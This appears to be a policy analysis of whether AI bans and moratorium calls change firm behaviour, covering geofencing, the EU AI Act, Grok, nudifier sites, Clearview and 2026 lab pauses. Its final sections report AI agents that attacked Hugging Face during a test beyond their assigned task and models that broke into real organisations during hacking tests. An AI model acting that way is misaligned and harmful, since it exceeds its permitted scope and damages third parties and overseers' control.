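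Bradford's theory has five conditions. The regulating state must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, making one version for the whole world must be cheaper or more practical than making several.

The size of the EU market gives a firm a reason to obey a ban inside Europe, but not to extend it to the rest of the world. In Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford says that few companies can afford to abandon trade with Europe. A firm can comply without doing so if it blocks the banned capability only in Europe and keeps selling everything else there.

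Europe's political will is less certain. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that announcing strict AI rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter. Experts quoted in University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describe recent changes to the AI Act as a "partial retreat". Those changes also added a prohibition on sexual images, so the retreat did not extend to bans. Still, a company that has seen one deadline postponed may expect more delays, and geofencing lets it wait without destroying anything.

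The two kinds of ban differ on the mobility condition. A use ban applies to customers in Europe, who mostly stay there, whereas a capability ban has to apply to laboratories, and most frontier laboratories are already outside Europe.

Prohibitions also do badly on the last condition, the cost of separate versions. Suppose a law only requires the invented firm to keep records of how it tests its system, at $0.05 billion a year. If the firm sells one documented version everywhere, it earns $1.95 billion. A separate undocumented version for the rest of the world would cost another $0.1 billion to maintain and save almost nothing, so the firm applies the European rule worldwide. But under a ban, the only compliant version lacks the capability, so selling it everywhere means giving up the whole $2 billion.

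In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung reached a similar view of the proposed AI Act. They expected some companies to apply its requirements on risk management, record-keeping and accuracy outside Europe, particularly in medical devices and some systems for managing workers. Separate versions of such products can be expensive if a rule affects a basic feature, because the developer must split the product early, which they call "early forking", and then maintain two sets of technology. They thought developers of general-purpose models might also comply worldwide, so that products built on the models would meet EU rules by default.

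They thought the Act's prohibitions were unlikely to change products outside Europe. The ban on subliminal techniques might affect the design of recommender systems, which choose what people see online, and companies might then use the European design everywhere. The ban on live facial recognition by police might influence other countries by shaping norms.

Siegmann and Anderljung also distinguish this effect on products from a second effect, in which other governments copy EU law. The second effect may matter more for a ban, because each state that adopts the same prohibition raises s. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, except on rules protecting individuals from the state's own use of AI. A ban that spread this way would probably still leave out the largest group of frontier developers, those in the United States.

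### What firms have withheld from Europe

Apple's new voice assistant, Siri AI, shows how finely a company can divide its market. In June 2026 Apple postponed it indefinitely on iPhones and iPads in the EU (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals. In a statement quoted in iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*, Apple said regulators wanted it to let any AI system read messages, make purchases and use other apps with little supervision by the user. Apple asked for an exemption of at least 18 months to build safeguards, and the European Commission refused. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) that nothing in the DMA prevents the launch and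 that the decision was Apple's.

When Siri AI came out in September, Apple offered it in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* noted that iPhone owners in Britain did get it, while China had to wait because of its own rules. Apple could still sell phones in Europe, so it risked only the sales that depend on the new assistant. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that much of the DMA would not strongly affect products abroad, and in this case they were right. But the DMA does not prohibit voice assistants, so the case is better evidence that geofencing is practical than of how companies respond to a ban.

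Some delays are short. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, an agent that carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. In mid-October Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) still listed it, along with Siri AI and Meta's Muse, among products largely missing from the EU. According to RTTNews, OpenAI has since extended Dots to the EU, Britain and Switzerland, though only US subscribers can use its payment feature.

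A company may also return to a market with a reduced product. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. A month after the request, Meta announced it would withhold its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. When the assistant reached 41 European countries, it mostly answered text queries, according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*.

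Geofencing is less common than these prominent cases suggest. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 LLM releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 per cent of them later in the EU than in the United States, or not there at all. In Britain the figure was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only after the period studied. They found no public releases delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of 2026.

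Firms' motives for delaying launches are harder to establish. Google's AI-written search summaries reached over 100 countries before they reached Europe, and CEPA, a policy institute, reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of slowing their launches to make a political point. The companies say they are being prudent. If the policymakers are right, geofencing benefits firms in a way that the model omits, because customers who miss a product may press their government to relax the rule. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, says in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) that he wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules.

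### Dangers that cross borders

Geofencing may be enough when the harm occurs where people use the product, as with the sixty states, but it does much less against a danger that crosses borders.

Suppose a model could help someone design a dangerous virus. Again with invented figures, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that one of its customers will cause an epidemic, and this risk is proportional to the number of customers. If the firm geofences and loses a quarter of them, the risk falls to 0.75 per cent. People in the banning states still face it, because an epidemic spreads across borders. If the danger comes from the firm's own laboratory, such as a system that escapes during testing, geofencing does not reduce it at all.

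Even the smaller figure assumes that the geofence works. Fortune (2025) found that Europeans were increasingly using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach blocked AI tools, with help from online guides. Someone planning a crime would have more reason to use one than someone who wants to make videos.

The banning states also lose any benefits of the model, such as help with vaccine research, but keep most of the risk. That makes the ban hard to defend to voters, especially if the promised safety depends on a foreign firm that has already complied with the letter of the law. Becker treats crime as one of many activities that harm other people. A firm that geofences harms the banning states without committing an offence there, so they have nothing to punish.

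The states can prevent a danger of this kind only if the firm drops the capability or never builds it. In the invented example, the states must account for 95 per cent of the market if the system already exists, or at least 45 per cent if it doesn't. Otherwise they need a different kind of pressure, such as denying the firm chips.

### What the model leaves out

Becker groups other influences on an offender, including willingness to break the law, in a catch-all variable. For an AI company, these influences could outweigh everything in the table.

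If a firm geofences its product, skilled staff can leave and customers outside the banning states can buy elsewhere. If either reaction cost the hypothetical firm more than $1.4 billion a year, it would do better to drop the capability. That is a high threshold, and keeping the capability may instead attract staff and customers, since some engineers want to work on the most powerful systems and some customers want to buy them.

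The founders' beliefs may matter more, especially where founders control the company and can accept lower profits. A founder who thinks a system might kill millions of people has a reason to stop that has nothing to do with money. Another founder may believe in the same danger but expect a less careful competitor to build the system anyway. That founder will put a very high value on being first, and will probably keep building however many sales the company loses.

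A firm's home state can lower p by shielding the firm, for example by threatening tariffs against any country that fines it. The state can also buy the capability for its own army, which raises the profit the firm can still make outside the geofence. But a home state can restrict a firm more effectively than foreign customers can. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models in 2026, the widely available Fable and a restricted version of Mythos. The paper suggests that American national security concerns may now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

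## Have laws against AI practices changed what firms do?

In the invented example, a one-in-ten chance of punishment was enough to make a large firm geofence. Real firms have reacted less uniformly. Clearview AI, an American face-search company, has reportedly paid none of nearly €100 million in European fines. Elon Musk's AI company restricted its chatbot in Britain before the regulator there announced any finding. The laws often coincided with lawsuits, protests or bad publicity, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to what firms did.

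### The AI Act's prohibited practices

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect;
- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse in unrelated or disproportionate ways;
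- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.

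The bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images joined the list on 2 December 2026.

A company that breaches the prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Article 99, which sets these penalties, took effect in August 2025, six months after the prohibitions. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000.

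Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy, summarise their training data and, for the most advanced models, address risks such as loss of control. None of these duties forbids a practice, so a fine under Article 101 would not be evidence that a ban had worked.

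The Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked some developers about safety and outside evaluation, and required more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data to provide one and to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It did not ask about prohibited practices. By early December 2026, nearly two years after the first prohibitions began to apply, there was no sign of a fine or a forced withdrawal under Article 5 of the AI Act.

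The lack of fines may mean that firms are obeying the laws, or that nobody is checking. Help Net Security dates the start of practical enforcement to August 2026. As late as June, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and the AI Office would divide the work on the new image ban.

Some of the prohibited practices also had few sellers before the bans. Hardly any European company offered social scoring, so companies could comply fully with that ban without changing anything. Emotion recognition did have sellers, but at least one large company, Microsoft, started to leave the business early. It announced in June 2022, about two years before the EU adopted the Act, that it would remove emotion inference from its face-analysis service. The Commission's original proposal would only have required companies to tell people about such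 software, so Microsoft can hardly have been obeying a ban, although it may have expected stricter rules. A count of workplaces that used emotion-reading software before and after February 2025 would be better evidence of the ban's effect than the number of fines.

### Grok and the older laws

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into Musk's social network X. Around the end of 2025, X users discovered that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request, and many asked it to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that estimated it from a sample.

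The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already required X, as one of the largest online platforms, to assess and reduce risks of this kind every year. Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok in its three reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

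Governments reacted within weeks. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA in January 2026. Ofcom, the British media regulator, also opened one, and could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission began a formal inquiry, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around 10 January without waiting for an investigation, and the Philippines followed a few days later.

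X retreated in steps. At the start of January it warned only that it would punish users who made illegal content. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make abusive images. The following week it said that the Grok account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images where they were illegal. But BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that the new limits did not cover Grok's built-in assistant. The three Asian governments restored access by early February after the company gave them assurances.

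The EU's ban on such tools cannot have caused these changes, because members of the European Parliament were only starting to call for it. X faced older laws on online platforms, data protection and abuse images. The blocks probably influenced the timing, since they cut off users at once while an investigation takes months. But California's attorney general opened an investigation in the same week as X's main concession, and newspapers around the world were covering the story, so X would probably have changed something even without the foreign regulators.

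The changes were also incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated images on the Grok platform. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Grok made sexualised images of people for Reuters reporters even after they told it the subjects had not consented. The same article reports that by mid-October, some nine months after the scandal, the company had stopped users in Britain from viewing, making or sharing pornography in the separate Grok app, and had barred companion chatbots such as "Ani" from sexually explicit conversation. The pornography restriction looks like geofencing, since it was for users in Britain.

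Ofcom had still not made even a provisional finding. It had finished gathering evidence and would next decide whether X had broken the law, after which X would have the right to reply. During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X closed the gap when Ofcom raised it. A company under investigation may make small fixes like this to improve its position, so a regulator can have some effect before it imposes a fine.

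The Commission's case also had no result by 3 December. Vergnolle notes that European regulators are under intense pressure from the American government to enforce the DSA less. She asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not finished enforcing the existing law. That is a fair question about X, but it is less persuasive for small websites that only make fake nude images of people, because they are not large platforms and never had to file risk reports.

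### The first days of the nudifier ban

The new prohibition covers purpose-built nudifiers and general image tools that lack adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its recitals, which explain the articles, that the prohibition should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make such images. The law firm William Fry's summary, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), suggests that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to prove that its safeguards were adequate.

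Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites' main effort to comply appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. He and a colleague uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

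This test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. A site could accept invented faces and reject real ones, though nothing suggests that these sites do. Testing with a real person's photograph would risk creating an image that the law forbids. Mantzarlis therefore proposes that regulators get either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal exemption to test them with volunteers' photographs.

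The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. If income is proportional to visits, they could obey the ban by blocking EU visitors and lose only about a sixth of their income. Nine of them had not done so, which suggests that they think the chance of punishment is very low.

They may be right. Only the AI Office has authority over AI systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and over those inside the largest online platforms, which would include Grok on X. National authorities are responsible for sites that use someone else's model. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The AI Office's inspectors can enter, search and seal premises only in the EU, and a website run from elsewhere may have none there. The fine is not much of a threat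 either, because for a small company it is capped at 7 per cent of turnover.

The Commission has started with larger companies. On the day the ban began, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It did this under the DSA, not the AI Act. Those companies earn a lot in Europe and would lose little by removing the apps, so they have strong reason to cooperate. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and the ban's effect can't be judged until some time after that.

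### Clearview AI

Clearview's software downloads pictures of faces from social networks, news sites and other public pages. It converts the geometry of each face into a string of numbers, according to the Czech article *60 miliard tváří* on Lupa.cz. A police officer uploads a photograph, and the software returns matching pictures with links to their sources. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing such biometric data to identify people except in narrow cases, such as with their explicit consent.

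European regulators have applied that prohibition repeatedly. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. According to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*, the Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview has not paid the fines and explains that the company has no establishment in the EU. Lupa.cz reports that Clearview has never appointed the European representative that the GDPR requires.

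TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces* reports that Clearview filed no objection to the Dutch decision and so lost the right to appeal. A company with money in the Netherlands would have had more reason to contest the fine.

The fines did not stop the practice either. Clearview AI said its database held more than 20 billion images when it settled a lawsuit in Illinois in 2022. A year later, it gave a figure of more than 30 billion in a statement on a British court case. By May 2025 the database held over 60 billion, so it had roughly tripled while the penalties accumulated. The AI Act has also prohibited the indiscriminate scraping of faces since February 2025, but a company that scrapes in America and sells to American police may be outside its scope.

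European authorities had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the software, and the Dutch regulator warned companies in the Netherlands that they may not use it. Regulators can enforce penalties against these customers because their offices and money are in Europe. Banning use of the software can close a market to Clearview, but it does not remove Europeans' photos from the company's database.

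British courts have spent years deciding whether data protection law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner fined the firm £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both the fine and the order in 2023 because it found that the regulator had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that British law does apply, because Clearview's clients use the service to identify people and analyse their behaviour. Clearview replies that it sells only to foreign law enforcement. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the dispute from 19 to 21 October 2026, more than four years after the fine (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

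In October 2025, Noyb tried another approach and filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of the GDPR are crimes. TRT World reports that the company's executives could face personal liability and even prison. Keeping the company's bank accounts in New York would not protect executives who travel to Europe. The case can proceed only if Austrian prosecutors take it up.

American law has had more effect on Clearview, though not on the size of the database. The company once sold access to private businesses as well as police. In 2020, while fighting lawsuits under an Illinois biometric privacy law, it told a court that it was cancelling the businesses' accounts. Its 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union made the change permanent for most private companies in the United States. Clearview said the settlement required no material change to its business, which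 is true only because it had already dropped these customers. Under the settlement, it also agreed not to give Illinois police access for a period.

A separate class action against Clearview is unresolved. Lawyers had valued its settlement at more than $50 million, but a federal appeals court threw the deal out in 2026, partly because it offered most of the class so little, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Meanwhile, the US immigration agency has been spending money on Clearview, according to Cushing and Masnick, who write for the technology blog Techdirt.

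### Police facial recognition in American cities

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. These laws applied to city departments, so companies could still legally offer the software elsewhere.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were not responding to a law when they limited sales of facial recognition in June 2020. They acted two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and set off protests across the country. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter about racial justice that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its product, Rekognition. The next day Microsoft said it did not sell facial recognition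 to American police departments and would not until the country had a national law.

The three halts followed two weeks of protests, after a year of city bans had produced none, which suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. The city bans probably helped make the practice controversial, as did research from 2018 onwards showing that commercial software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

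The companies gave up very little. Microsoft said it had no sales of this kind to stop. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, paid about $7 a month for its searches. Other suppliers, including NEC, Idemia and Clearview, kept selling to police.

Some of the restraint has lasted. In 2021 Amazon extended its halt until further notice. In 2024 Microsoft tightened its terms to forbid American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. But IBM went back to related work abroad. The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported in 2023 that it had won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM replied that the system was not the general-purpose technology it had renounced.

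Virginia and New Orleans relaxed their restrictions on police use of facial recognition in 2022. *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities prohibited. Such evasion is easy because the public cannot see a search being run.

### What the firms stood to lose

| Case | Assets in the banning territory | Visibility of a breach | Worth of the practice to the firm | What changed |
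|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's original prohibitions | Large for established suppliers | Low; much of the use is inside workplaces or police forces | Probably small for large suppliers | Unknown; no fine has come to light |
| Grok | Large: users, advertising and subscriptions | Very high; many images appeared publicly on X | Modest, as one feature among many | Partial limits, some by country |
| Nudifier sites | Apparently few | High; anyone can visit the sites | Nearly all of their income | Little in the first days |
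| Clearview in Europe | None | High; the company announces the size of its database | The whole business | Some lost customers; the database grew |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Large, but the city bans did not threaten them | Low; police run searches privately | Very small | Sales halts, mainly after protests |

The visibility of a breach seems to matter least. Clearview advertises the practice regulators fine it for, and nudifier sites offer their service to every visitor. A regulator has to notice a breach before it can act, but it can do little if the firm has no assets or operations it can reach.

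Grok and the nudifier sites are the most useful comparison because they supplied the same kind of image to people in the same countries. X gave way in part, and most of the sites apparently did not. X's larger assets in Europe could explain this, but so could the practice's smaller importance to its business, since X can drop sexual images and remain a social network. Across all five rows of the table, the firms with large assets in the banning territory cared little about the practice, and the firms that depended on it had few or no assets there, so the table cannot show which factor explains how firms responded.

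Large AI developers have customers, offices and contracts in many of the states that might ban a frontier capability, as X does. But a capability central to their next model could be worth as much to them as the face database is to Clearview. None of these cases involved a firm in that position.

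## Have outsiders' calls for a moratorium stopped any firm?

No frontier developer is known to have halted a training run because outsiders asked it to. European regulators could fine Clearview, even though they couldn't collect the money. Scientists and campaigners have no such power, so a firm will heed their call for a moratorium only if it agrees with them or fears for its reputation. But OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their own work in 2026, and their chief executives now call for slower progress, so the campaigners may have had some influence.

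### Six months in 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

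More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who headed the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. Neither company had a language model near GPT-4's level, so they could sign without having to stop any work. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Musk was quietly founding a company to compete with the ones he wanted to pause.

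In May, the second month of the proposed pause, Google (2023) said that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". Google announced the finished model that December and claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, so this was the kind of training run the signatories wanted to stop.

OpenAI's behaviour looks more like compliance, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not announce a change of plan. He said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He was correcting a claim in an earlier version of the letter, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He gave no sign that OpenAI was pausing anything else, and the company had recently announced plug-ins that let GPT-4 take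 actions on a user's behalf. A developer with no training run under way gives up nothing by not starting one, and nobody outside OpenAI could check Altman's statement.

Six months after the letter, Gizmodo (2023) concluded that the industry had sped up. No government had imposed the fallback moratorium.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed competition, which he called "a race to the bottom" in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. His explanation fits the earlier example of a firm that values being first, which has less to lose by stopping if its rivals stop too. The letter asked for a joint pause but gave laboratories no way to check whether their rivals had stopped.

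### The superintelligence statement

The institute's next major appeal, the statement of 22 October 2025, was shorter but went further. In about thirty words, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support.

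Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the requirement for scientific agreement but not the one for public support, which would keep a system illegal if voters didn't want it, even if every scientist considered it safe. The statement also names no body to judge when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. Because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, a developer can say that none of its current training runs falls under the prohibition.

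The signatories had little in common politically. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 134,000 people have signed. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* noted that Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had not signed.

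Two weeks later Microsoft launched a superintelligence team under Suleyman. He told Fortune (2025) that a new arrangement with OpenAI left Microsoft "free to pursue our own superintelligence". He promised a "humanist" version that would bring specific, safe benefits, but he did not make the work wait for a scientific consensus or a public vote.

At about the same time, OpenAI published its own position. It described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and wrote that no one should deploy them without being able to "robustly align and control them", meaning to make them pursue what people intend and to stop them if they don't. This condition limits deployment, whereas the campaigners' statement forbids development, so OpenAI could accept its own condition and keep training. It did acknowledge that the whole field might one day need to slow down to study these systems.

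### Biologists who stopped, and start-ups that did not

The 2023 letter mentions human cloning and heritable genetic modification as technologies that society has already paused. Biologists have also halted their own work, starting with a different technique. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried about bacteria that would resist antibiotics or carry genes from tumour viruses. Researchers seem to have respected the request.

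In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the halt with rules based on risk. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

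The people who agreed to wait at Asilomar were the ones who could do the experiments. Most of them worked at universities and depended on public funding, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. But an outsider had played a part in 1971, when Robert Pollack, a researcher at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object to his plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria. Berg put the experiment off. Pollack had no power over him, but he worked in a related field, and Berg had no investors waiting for a product.

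The outcome was different for heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The superintelligence statement has almost the same two conditions. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of the CRISPR editing tool, called for a global moratorium in the journal *Nature*, and in 2025 three industry and professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for one lasting ten years.

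Some of the people calling for a moratorium understand the technique as well as anyone, but they do not run the start-ups pursuing it. At least three American companies, Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards edited embryos in 2025. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed that editing was safe. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had been looking for a country that would allow the procedure and had considered the United Arab Emirates. It had to look abroad because Congress has barred the US drug regulator since 2015 from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. None of the three companies had announced such a pregnancy by the end of 2025. The calls for a moratorium did not keep investors or founders out of the field, and the American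 law has so far mainly changed where a company might seek approval.

### Calls from inside the laboratories

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved that day's list of signatories. It has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533 of the entries, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders signed.

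The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. They did not ask their own companies to stop, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a pause. Amodei could therefore sign it as a chief executive without immediately changing anything at Anthropic. The employees gave the same explanation as Tegmark did in 2023, that no company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that this view was spreading among the industry's leaders and that Altman had discussed a "need" to slow AI development.

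In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons, neither of which is a petition or a campaign. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors. The second is that in July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test, going well beyond their assigned task. He thinks more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

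Amodei proposes three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, who can report whether a company keeps its promises but don't slow its training runs. Rival companies would have to agree to the limits on progress, and Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. He also says that pacing progress doesn't mean halting training.

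Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk endorsed the essay but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Those capabilities would still exist inside the companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes a more cynical reading, that the essay is marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. That is possible, but a company preparing to sell shares also has reasons not to tell investors that its product should improve more slowly.

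Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation, along with Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example of caution, and that its example encourages others to do both.

### What made the firms pause

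OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some work in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in the part of its reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. These halts followed the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

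At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests of their hacking skills. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external evaluations of those skills and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

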